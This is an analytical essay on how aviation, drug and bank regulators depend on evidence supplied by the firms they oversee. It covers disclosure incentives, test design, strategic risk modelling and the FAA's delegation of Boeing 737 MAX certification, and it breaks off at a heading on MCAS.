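# Regulators' reliance on industry-supplied technical data in aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, and what it implies for frontier AI

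## Why regulators use data supplied by the companies they regulate

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks base their decisions largely on evidence from the companies they regulate. An aircraft manufacturer tests its own design and sends the results to the aviation authority. A drug company pays for the clinical trials that the drug agency reviews, and a large bank estimates the risk of its own loans. Industry-supplied data is technical evidence that a regulated company produces, selects or analyses and that its regulator uses to make decisions. The arrangement is mostly deliberate, and it gives the company influence over what the regulator believes. This matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because governments learn much of what they know about those models from the companies that train them.

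Regulators use company data because the company that makes a product holds the evidence about it. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, an analysis of how regulators get information from companies, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) write that government scientists can study earthquakes or infectious disease as easily as industry can, but are at a disadvantage when the question concerns a particular product or factory. The company has paid for the tests, heard the complaints of customers and workers, and employed the specialists, and it owns the production line and the records. IBM, for instance, kept databases that tracked the chemicals in its manufacturing, its employees' exposure to them and those employees' medical histories. The company's advantage is greater when a regulator wants to know what could be done differently, since a car maker can say far better than an agency what a safer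 design would cost and how long it would take to bring into production.

Agencies can struggle to reproduce what a company already knows. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of David Kessler, who as head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine to their products. An FDA laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. Its staff then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have carried added nicotine, also without result. Kessler soon found much more valuable information within the industry.

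An agency also cannot simply order a company to hand over everything. It needs authority from Congress, which it lacks on many issues. The FDA, for example, had no general subpoena power when it tried to regulate tobacco. An agency also has to know what to ask for, because companies that release the precise information requested rarely add anything to it. This makes it harder for officials to investigate when they do not yet know where the problem lies.

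### Three regulatory systems

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft's design meets US safety rules and, if it does, issues a type certificate approving the design and all its component parts. The U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. § 44704* requires the FAA to carry out the tests it considers necessary for safety or make the applicant do so. In practice the applicant carries out most of them. The FAA's regulations, in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, require the manufacturer to carry out all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, submit the design with test reports and computations, and state in writing that it has complied. The FAA may run any test of its own, though normally only after the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft matches its drawings. The agency then makes the findings needed for the certificate, but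 under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it lets a unit of the manufacturer's employees make some of them on its behalf. The FAA still depends on the manufacturer after approval, because the manufacturer must report certain failures within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred.

The FDA decides whether a new drug may go on sale in the United States, but it does not ordinarily run trials of its own. According to Dorsney's *The Drug Approval Process*, the law requires the sponsor, the company that runs or pays for the trials and applies for approval, to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The sponsor first proposes its human trials to the FDA in an investigational new drug application. After the trials, it files a New Drug Application with reports on all studies, data and analyses. If the application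 is complete, an FDA review team has 6 to 10 months to decide, according to the agency's patient guide *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, and the agency may ask a committee of outside experts for advice.

Bank supervisors set the minimum capital that a bank must hold for as long as it operates. Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes, and most of it is the owners' stake. A bank with $100 of loans and $92 of debts, including deposits, has $8 of capital, so it can lose $8 on its loans and still repay everyone. Governments require a minimum because they insure deposits and lend to banks in an emergency, and capital makes the owners bear the first losses. The minimum for each asset is its value multiplied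 by a risk weight and a required percentage. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a 6% requirement and a 20% risk weight mean that a bank needs $1.20 of capital for $100 of assets (6% × 20% × $100). At a 100% weight, the standard for most corporate loans, it would need $6. Regulators prescribe the weights for most banks, but the nine largest and most complex US institutions must also use an advanced approach, in which they model risk themselves.

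### The five steps of producing evidence

The table shows who designs the test, runs it, analyses the results, reports them and checks the work in each industry. The aviation column follows the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), which divides certification into phases and lists the applicant's and the agency's tasks in each. The banking column covers banks that model their own risk, and the "test" is calculating how much the bank might lose.

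| Step | Aircraft design | New drug | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Manufacturer drafts a plan; FAA evaluates it | Sponsor proposes the trials to the FDA | Regulators write the rules; bank builds its model within them |
| Running it | Manufacturer; FAA oversees flight tests | Sponsor | Bank |
| Analysing it | Manufacturer | Sponsor | Bank |
| Reporting it | Manufacturer | Sponsor | Bank |
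| Checking it | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | FDA reviewers and site inspectors | Government examiners |

The company does most of the work in the first four rows, and the government's effort falls mainly in the last, so the government's checks depend on choices made much earlier. According to the FAA, aircraft certification begins with a briefing in which the manufacturer explains the proposed aircraft and its systems. From that briefing, the agency makes its first assessment of risk and decides how many staff the project needs. If the briefing makes a novel system sound routine, the FAA may assign too few people to it, and later reports will not necessarily correct that impression.

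Banking has a partial exception. Large banks run stress tests on themselves, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also runs its own, which project banks' losses in a hypothetical downturn. It chooses the scenario, which for 2026 is a severe global recession with heightened stress in property markets and corporate debt, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government therefore designs, runs and analyses these tests itself, though it still needs the banks' records of what they own.

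### Four forms of distortion

A company in this position can give its regulator a false picture without saying anything false. Distortion here means the gap between what the regulator believes and what it would believe if it had all the company's evidence and an impartial analysis of it, whether the gap is accidental or deliberate.

Most simply, a company can withhold relevant evidence from the regulator. Coglianese and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that tobacco companies knew of the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical companies knew of the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before the government did. A reviewer who sees only the submitted file has little chance of detecting what is missing.

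Favourable assumptions enter when a company has to estimate a number without enough evidence. The safety assessment of an aircraft may need a figure for how quickly a pilot will react to a fault, and the design will appear safer if the manufacturer assumes fast reactions. If the manufacturer writes the assumption down, an FAA engineer can at least dispute it.

In selective analysis, a company analyzes its results in several ways and reports the one that suits it. Suppose a sponsor tests a drug that does nothing, measuring 20 independent outcomes that each have a 5% chance of looking like a success by chance alone. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report on that outcome alone could be accurate in every figure and still mislead, and a reviewer would need to know about the other 19 to notice.

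Strategic modelling means building or adjusting a model with the regulator's use of its output in mind. A bank can gain from this by lowering its capital requirement. If it has $100 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to 6% of risk-weighted assets, a model that produces an average risk weight of 50% leads to $3 billion of capital, while one that produces 35% leads to $2.1 billion. Both models might fit the bank's past losses about equally well, so a supervisor who objects has to argue about statistical method with the people who built the model and know it best.

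This definition does not cover ignorance that the company shares with the regulator. Coglianese and colleagues point out that companies have reason not to generate unwelcome information, because knowledge of a hazard can bring pressure for expensive changes. Checking reports more carefully will not reveal the results of a test that was never run, but a regulator with a say in the design of the tests can require that test.

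### Dependence and capture

These distortions can occur even when the regulator is neither weak nor friendly to industry. Dependence means that a regulator gets its information from the companies it oversees, while regulatory capture means that it comes to serve their interests. Kessler's FDA needed information from inside the tobacco industry, but it is hard to describe as captured because it was trying to regulate the tobacco companies against their will. A regulator can also be captured without being dependent. An agency might measure a factory's emissions with its own instruments, find that they exceed the limit, and waive the penalty because its senior officials hope to work for the company one day.

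The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Limits on officials' later employment might have preserved the penalty in that example, but they would not help an FDA statistician whose only data come from the sponsor's trials. Independent measurements would help the statistician but would not change the captured agency.

Dependence may still lead to capture over time. Coglianese and colleagues cite the legal scholar Steven Croley, who suggested that agencies relying heavily on the interests they regulate for information become "unwittingly biased" in their favour. They view close relations more favourably themselves, because an official on good terms with a company can ask follow-up questions and get background that a formal demand would not bring out. They argue that a selective sort of capture by individual firms may even serve the public if it yields information that leads to better rules.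 But such exchanges work best informally and out of sight. Coglianese and colleagues accept that this conflicts with the transparency that guards against abuse, and they want administrative law to balance the two. That seems right, but it leaves outsiders with little means of telling a useful contact from an improper one.

### The case for reliance

The most obvious reason to have companies do the testing is cost. If agencies ran the tests themselves, taxpayers would pay to develop private products, including the many that fail, and the agencies would need laboratories and specialists on the scale of the industries they oversee. Decisions would also take longer. The FDA can decide on a drug within months because the sponsor has already finished the trials, and repeating them could add years during which patients went without an effective drug. Coglianese and colleagues consider government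 efforts to replicate information that companies already hold "at best duplicative", and would use them only as a last resort, after attempts to extract the information had failed.

Reliance also places the burden of proof on the applicant, so the regulator does not have to prove the product dangerous. A manufacturer that cannot show compliance gets no certificate, and the FDA can refuse even to file an incomplete application. The FAA has gone further. The third edition of its certification guide, written with industry, describes a planned transition towards "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency in applicants' compliance work.

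Commercial aviation provides the strongest evidence in favor of the system. No US passenger carrier had an airliner crash with heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025, and manufacturers had done most of the testing on the aircraft those carriers flew. This record suggests that company-supplied evidence has value. It is less clear how much credit belongs to certification, since pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of earlier accidents all contributed. The record also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, though the FAA had approved the aircraft's design.

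## When a company discloses bad news to its regulator

A company may disclose bad news to its regulator even when no law requires it to, because the regulator might assume something worse if the company stayed silent. Economists call this argument unravelling. Regulators cannot always rely on it to stop companies from withholding evidence, because it depends on conditions that regulators often cannot meet. Even full disclosure gives limited protection if the company designed the test.

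### The unravelling argument

Suppose drugs come in five equally common quality levels, from 1 to 5. Each company knows its drug's level and can either prove it to the regulator at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. The regulator treats drugs it believes are better more favourably, for instance by approving them for more patients. If every company stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average level, 3, so companies at levels 4 and 5 would gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the remaining drugs average 2, so companies at level 3 disclose as well. The average then falls to 1.5, so companies at level 2 also disclose. Only companies at level 1 stay silent, and the regulator can infer their drugs' level from their silence.

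Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this result in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can be as vague as he likes but cannot say anything false. If he says only that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a sensible buyer concludes that it does not exceed the standard by much. When the buyer acts on what he learns and considers the salesman's motives, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom suggests that similar models apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. He credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which Grossman also published in 1981.

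Milgrom acknowledges that he makes strong assumptions about the buyer, who can verify both the facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." The buyer also has time to read everything. If the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows him the most favourable ones. A regulator that sees the best three of ten test results can infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but not how bad they are. Its estimates may be right on average but badly wrong about a particular product.

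### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling weakens when the regulator does not know whether the company has any evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when its release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One of his explanations, which much later work builds on, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent about a bad one, and the buyer cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

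Suppose that only half the companies in the drug example have studied their drug's quality, and that the others cannot prove they have no results. Companies with evidence at levels 3, 4 and 5 disclose it, while those at levels 1 and 2 keep quiet. Most of the silent companies have no evidence, and their drugs average level 3, so the regulator's best estimate for the silent group is about 2.6. A company at level 2 would therefore lower its rating by disclosing. About 29% of the silent companies are hiding a bad result, but the regulator does not know which, so it overrates those companies' drugs and underrates the drugs of companies with no evidence.

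If 90% of companies have evidence, the estimate for a drug whose company stays silent falls to about 1.7, so companies at level 2 disclose. The regulator can therefore get companies to disclose some bad results just by learning which studies took place. Public registration of clinical trials can provide this information, because the sponsor announces a trial before its results exist.

### Costly disclosure, unverifiable claims and approval by default

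Disclosure may also harm the company, since evidence of a hazard can help people who are suing it and technical data can help its competitors. If that harm outweighs the benefit of being seen as one quality level higher, a company at level 2 will not disclose to distinguish itself from one at level 1, and the unravelling stops early.

These costs complicate the case for giving a regulator more sources of evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, one informant may reveal less because another reveals more, and the recipient can be worse off. When concealment or falsification is costly instead, informants can encourage each other to reveal more. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, model a manager who discloses to investors and find that public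 information can increase voluntary disclosure. These results suggest that an independent source of data is more likely to help a regulator that also makes concealment costly.

If the regulator could not verify any of a company's claims, every company in the drug example would claim level 5 and the regulator would go back to assuming level 3. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed unverifiable claims in 1982. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) compares its own model with some that penalise a lie more the further it is from the truth, and with others, such as Milgrom's, that let the sender omit facts but not lie. A company's submission to a regulator usually mixes these cases. An FDA reviewer can check a laboratory record, but an FAA engineer will find it harder to check a colleague's judgement that a failure is extremely unlikely.

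A sceptical regulator must also be willing to act on its suspicions. Milgrom's buyer can simply buy less, but a regulator may be unwilling to refuse approval, for example if patients have no other treatment or airlines have already ordered the aircraft. If it would approve even a drug it believed to be at level 1, companies would lose nothing by staying silent. The regulator could threaten to refuse incomplete applications, but a company that expects it to give in will ignore the threat. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a related result, that a sender gains nothing by informing someone who would already make the decision the sender wants. This supports placing the burden of proof on the applicant, though that requirement only works if companies believe the regulator will refuse.

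### Designing the test

A company that discloses everything can still choose what to test and how. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how much this freedom can help, using the example of a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but chooses how to investigate. To apply their numbers to drugs, suppose that 30 of every 100 drugs are effective and that the regulator approves any drug it thinks is at least 50% likely to work. The regulator approves none without a test and 30 with a perfectly accurate one.

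The sponsor can do better by designing a less accurate test, which every effective drug passes, along with three in seven of the ineffective ones. Of the 100 drugs, 30 effective and 30 ineffective ones pass (3/7 × 70 = 30). A drug that passes therefore has a 50% chance of working, which is just enough for approval, so the regulator approves 60 drugs. The 40 that fail are all ineffective. The sponsor has reported every result honestly, and the regulator knows how the test works and why the sponsor chose it.

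This test is worthless to the regulator. If the regulator had rejected all 100 drugs without any evidence, it would have made 70 correct decisions. With the test, it correctly approves 30 drugs and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70 correct decisions. A drug that passes is as likely to work as not, so the regulator would do no better by rejecting it.

A higher standard of proof reduces the number of ineffective drugs that are approved. If a share *p* of drugs is effective and the regulator approves a drug only when the probability that it works is at least *t*, which is higher than *p*, the sponsor's best test wins approval for a share *p*/*t*. In the example, 30 drugs are effective. At a threshold of 75%, the regulator approves those 30 and 10 ineffective ones. At 90%, it approves about 33 drugs, of which about 3 are ineffective. The sponsor chooses a more accurate test at the higher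 threshold because a vague one would no longer persuade the regulator. The example understates the drawback of a strict threshold, because real trials contain chance variation that the sponsor cannot remove, and a strict threshold would also keep some effective drugs off the market.

The regulator could also influence the test directly. If it required a test that all the effective drugs but only 10% of the ineffective ones would pass, it would approve 37 drugs, 30 of them effective, and decide correctly on 93 of the 100.

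A sponsor can design a trial that resembles the one in the example, though not as precisely. It might choose a surrogate endpoint (a measurement used in place of the benefit that matters to patients) that improves with every effective drug and also with some useless ones. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give an example from an earlier stage of development, in which a drug company chooses which animal tests to run before it asks the FDA to allow human trials. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which can commission outside studies of smoking and limit the studies' precision.

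Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sponsor has the same advantage even if it may conceal results, as long as the regulator knows which test it ran and can verify what it reports. Unravelling then leads the sponsor to disclose the results, but it keeps the benefit of having designed the test. The paper also finds that no other form of communication would serve the sponsor better, so it could not win more than 60 approvals from a regulator that reasons correctly, even by lying or withholding evidence. This limit does not hold for a regulator that fails to suspect missing trials.

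### Banks that choose their own risk models

A bank that sets its capital requirement with its own model, known as an internal model, has a choice much like the sponsor's choice of test. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) analyses a bank that knows which of several models best describes its loans, while the regulator does not. A more optimistic model lets the bank lend more with the same capital. With $6 billion of capital, for example, it can lend $75 billion at a requirement of 8% and $150 billion at 4%. The shareholders keep the profits if the loans do well, while deposit insurance covers losses beyond the bank's capital. Misreporting has drawbacks, since the bank must convince its supervisor and may make worse decisions with a bad model, but a bank will exaggerate its safety until those drawbacks outweigh the gain.

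Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem and separates it from honest error. A single bad estimate does not show which one caused it. Colliard cites Goldman Sachs's losses in August 2007, when there were several events in a row that the bank's models put at once in 10¹³⁵ years. The models were plainly wrong, but Goldman may have believed them. Colliard proposes checking when banks become optimistic, because strategic optimism should increase when demand for loans rises or capital rules tighten, while honest errors should not. Several studies of banks' reported risk have found patterns broadly consistent with strategic choice.

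The strongest remedy in the model is to penalize a bank for losses that were unlikely according to its own report. Suppose that a large loss has a 1% probability at a safe bank and a 10% probability at a risky one, and that either bank gains $20 million by reporting low risk. If a bank that reported low risk must pay $500 million after a large loss, the expected penalty is $5 million for the safe bank and $50 million for the risky one. The safe bank still gains by reporting low risk, but the risky bank does better by reporting honestly. Since 1996, supervisors have used a version of this for trading risk by requiring more capital from banks whose losses exceed their own estimates too often. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) adds that the best penalty is smaller for a more risk-averse bank.

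Penalties work poorly when the models disagree only about extreme losses. By the time such losses occur, a bank that reported low risk and borrowed heavily may have failed and have no money left to pay a fine. Colliard gives the example of Dexia, which had good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation. The regulator could rescue only banks that had warned of high risk, so that their shareholders kept something, but rescues may have other undesirable effects. Requiring every bank to hold enough capital to survive until a penalty was possible would reduce lending by safe banks, and rewarding banks for reporting high risk could be very expensive.

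If the regulator cannot use penalties at all, Colliard recommends capital requirements that depend less on what the bank reports. Suppose the ideal requirements are 4% for a safe bank and 8% for a risky one. A risky bank with $6 billion of capital could then double its lending by passing as safe. If the regulator sets the requirements at 5% and 7% instead, the same lie increases the bank's lending by only 40%, from about $86 billion to $120 billion. However, the safe bank then has to hold more capital than its risk justifies, and the risky bank holds less than its risk justifies.

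Supervisors can also discourage misreporting by auditing banks' models. Colliard (2019) finds that they should combine audits with capital requirements that are less sensitive to risk, which weaken the incentive to cheat and so reduce the cost of auditing. But a national supervisor may tolerate biased models if international authorities set capital ratios that differ from the ones it prefers.

Colliard is more critical of leverage ratios, which set a minimum ratio of capital to total lending regardless of risk. In the 2015 version, a leverage ratio forces the safest banks to lend less, which pushes up interest rates and makes it more profitable for riskier banks to understate their risk and lend more. This objection is limited to cases where several banks compete for borrowers. With a single bank, the ratio always reduces misreporting. Colliard also accepts that a leverage ratio may help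 if the errors are honest, so a supervisor that cannot tell honest errors from strategic ones has some reason to keep the ratio.

### What the regulator can change

A legal duty to disclose helps when a company's silence could have an innocent explanation, but only if the regulator has some chance of discovering a violation. If a company gains $20 million by hiding a result and expects a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make disclosure the more profitable choice. The duty may also give companies another reason to avoid tests that could produce unwelcome results.

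A regulator can more easily learn that a test took place, since the company can register it in advance and recording it takes little expertise. A company could still run private tests beforehand and register only those it expects to pass.

Regulatory control of test design addresses the problem of uninformative tests, which disclosure does not, but it demands more of the regulator. Officials have to recognise an uninformative test when a company proposes it, because getting a better one after the results are in may require another trial.

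A regulator that penalises inaccurate reports needs less technical knowledge at the start, because it can wait and compare the company's claims with what happens. These penalties work well for frequent, measurable outcomes such as trading losses, but poorly for rare disasters, which may not occur for years and may leave the company unable to pay.

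## Delegated certification: Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Because airliner crashes are rare, the FAA has to check a design before passengers fly, and the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Under this arrangement, called delegation, employees of the regulated company make findings on the regulator's behalf.

Under delegation, one Boeing engineer may write the report that shows compliance and another may accept it on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA remains responsible for the finding. Delegation differs from self-certification, in which a company declares on its own authority that its product meets the rules, as car makers do in the United States, and from third-party certification, in which an outside body assesses the product.

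### From individual designees to company units

The FAA has delegated some work to companies since 1956, according to *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The agency also relied on individuals called designated engineering representatives, who worked for manufacturers or as independent consultants. The FAA appointed them itself, and each had an FAA contact who supervised the work.

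A 2005 rule created the ODA programme, and by November 2009 the FAA had moved every delegated organisation into it. The FAA now authorises the company, which runs a unit of employees who make the findings. A company with enough experience can appoint the unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that Boeing managers and advisers stood between the company's designees, the employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA's engineers. The FAA wanted fewer questions from the designees. But after the crashes it commissioned an outside review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which concluded that the new layers prevented designees from communicating their concerns freely. One engineer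 who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier designees expected to lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. Boeing had always paid the designees it employed, but now it also chose them and controlled much of their contact with the FAA.

### How the FAA divides up the findings

A certification plan sets out which safety rules apply to part of an aircraft and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them, for instance by a flight test or a calculation. Someone has to accept the plan before the work goes ahead. On the 737 MAX, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the plans at first and more of them later. JATR did not think the FAA commonly did this with other companies.

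The FAA also decides which findings to make itself. It is supposed to delegate findings on designs that are well understood or low in risk, and to stay directly involved in those on designs that are new or critical to safety. After Boeing's tests, a unit member reviews the results and makes the finding if the FAA has delegated it; otherwise, an FAA engineer does. The FAA then reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the type certificate.

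The FAA can legally rescind a delegation at any time, but on the MAX it mostly delegated more as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated documents included safety assessments covering MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Delegating a task late in a project can be reasonable, since a new feature may have become familiar by then. But the FAA's engineers also need to become familiar with it, and JATR thought they might have been too little involved to judge whether parts of the design complied.

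Press accounts often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work. The nearest official figure is 94%, which the House committee takes from the inspector general, and it covers four US manufacturers in 2018. It is a share of all certification activities, so a routine approval counts as much as a safety assessment of the flight controls. On the MAX, the FAA ultimately delegated 87% of the tasks and kept the other 12. None of these percentages measures how much of the important judgement the FAA gave up. The 12 tasks it kept might have been enough if they were the ones that mattered most to safety.

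The FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit had 45 staff by JATR's count, including 24 engineers, of whom six were senior. The inspector general counted 42 staff, 23 of them engineers. That is about one engineer for every 60 unit members, with about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The same engineers also made the findings the FAA had kept for itself. If the FAA had kept more findings without hiring more people, the engineers would have had less time to check the unit's work.

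### Pressure on unit members

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the members of its unit, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39% reported undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. About 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives.

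The committee's staff say in one place that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they "perceived potential" pressure. The second description is weaker and probably closer to the survey's wording, since Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* also refers to "potential undue pressure". Bloomberg adds that the survey covered employees working on a range of airliners, so it is good evidence of a problem in the unit but does not show that pressure changed a particular finding on the MAX. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure, but that does not address the concern of those who were afraid to report it.

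Later surveys asked different questions, so they do not form a clear trend. The Spokesman-Review reports that 44% of respondents described undue pressure in 2019 and 37% were concerned about retaliation. When the FAA itself questioned Boeing employees between May and July 2021, 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacion al Dia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). In a later company survey, 49% of the engineers thought interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that about 24% feared retaliation in a survey Boeing commissioned. This suggests some improvement, but a quarter is still a lot for people whose job is to tell their employer when a design does not comply.

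Unit members also failed to pass on information when there was no sign of pressure. The House committee found several cases in which members knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA, sometimes because no rule required them to. In 2017, for example, one member knew that a cockpit alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was not critical to safety, but the approved design included it, and Boeing went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers. A duty to report might have helped here even if every member had felt no pressure.

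### The inspector general's warnings

The inspector general had criticised the programme well before the crashes. In June 2011 auditors told the FAA to monitor unit members better and to train its own engineers for their new role. In 2015 they found that the FAA could not reliably work out how many people it needed to oversee the companies. Its staffing model left out the office that oversaw Boeing, the largest of those companies.

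The 2015 audit also shows how the FAA used its existing staff. At the six offices the auditors visited, 70 of 159 inspectors and engineers had not completed the minimum number of inspections. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people and had reviewed the work of nine in a year, when a proper sample would have been almost 60. About half of the 123 problems the FAA had found at five companies were minor, such as a company using its marketing name instead of its official one on a technical document. A case about informal notes left in a project folder took more than a year to resolve.

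After the crashes, the Department of Transportation's inspector general returned to the subject in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). According to HSToday, the auditors concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had affected the result. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that these limitations led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and that the FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Stricter enforcement of the existing process would not have been enough, since both had followed it and the FAA still misunderstood MCAS.

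### The 2020 Act and the expert panel

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but placed new conditions on it. The FAA must now approve new members of design companies' units, which restores part of the control it had over individual designees, and companies may not stop members from talking to FAA staff. The Act also bars the agency from delegating findings on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the Act also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing hazards before they cause an accident.

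The Act also told the FAA to limit companies' interference with unit members. In September 2022 the FAA ordered companies to report allegations of interference and resolve them promptly. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a Department of Transportation OIG audit of aircraft production rather than design, found that Boeing had been taking almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation. After Boeing revised its procedures in June 2023, it did so within seven days, but it often left out details the FAA needed to judge the case. The FAA had closed only 14 of 34 allegations, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days, so Boeing could deliver an aircraft long before the FAA decided whether someone had pressured the person inspecting it.

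The Act also created the ODA Expert Review Panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. It also found that people across the company did not thoroughly understand the safety management procedures, which Senator Cantwell's office (2024) highlighted. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted them all in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

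### Returning authority to Boeing

In November 2019, after the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for that aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Issuing it is the last step before delivery, and FAA managers told the inspector general that unit members were most likely to face undue pressure at this stage. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft for inspection at any time, but the FAA made it book inspections in advance, which limited the scope for rushing an inspector.

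In August 2023 FAA officials began the process of returning this authority to Boeing. The official who drafted the request believed the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved, but when the inspector general's auditors analysed that official's own data on the 737, they found that the average number of problems per final inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The rise may have reflected stricter FAA inspectors rather than worse aircraft, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. The managers involved did not know about the open pressure investigations, and the FAA could not produce any written criteria for returning the authority. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in January 2024.

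The FAA promised to write the criteria by the end of September 2025. In the meantime it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025, the same term it had granted in 2022, when Boeing had asked for five. On September 29, 2025, it let the unit resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors regularly found fewer faults than the FAA's on the same production line, the FAA would have reason to suspect leniency or pressure. The comparison would be unreliable, however, if Boeing saved its better aircraft for the FAA's weeks. The FAA also gave itself until September 2027 to fix the database its inspectors use to follow up violations, which could not readily show whether a violation was a repeat, and until March 2028 to train the inspectors on the changes.

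### The dispute over delegation

The FAA has good practical reasons to delegate. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. Aviation authorities around the world also delegate, to use manufacturers' knowledge of their own products. In 2012 a joint government-industry committee recommended that the FAA expand the programme, although one of the committee's two chairs was a Boeing employee who worked on Boeing's ODA. Industry representatives also complained that FAA reviewers concentrated on paperwork and neglected safety-critical items, and the inspector general's count of minor findings supports this complaint.

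In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff and other aviation workers objected to a plan that they said would reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on audits after approval. They argued that such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features and that the aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then. They also thought it contrary to human nature to expect that a company with a large financial incentive would always make the right finding. The unions had jobs to protect, but many FAA employees shared their concerns about delegation. In a survey that the FAA commissioned in 2019 and 2020, 54% of respondents in its certification service said that it did not delegate appropriately, although only a quarter of the wider safety organisation took part.

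Even when the FAA makes findings itself, its decisions may not be independent. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The FAA had the information and expertise in both cases, so the problem was closer to regulatory capture than to dependence on Boeing, and taking work back from Boeing would not have solved it.

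The MAX is strong evidence that the FAA should not delegate certification of a new feature before it understands the feature, or let the company control what its unit members tell the agency. It is much weaker evidence against delegating routine findings, which the FAA could not take over without many more engineers.

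## What the FAA was told about the 737 MAX flight-control software

When the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, it did not properly understand the aircraft's new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had withheld some facts. Other information reached the FAA but rested on a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots react, and a good deal more was spread across so many documents and offices that nobody put it together. These failures overlapped, but they call for different remedies. A stricter duty to disclose, for example, would not correct an assumption that came from the FAA's own guidance.

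### How MCAS worked

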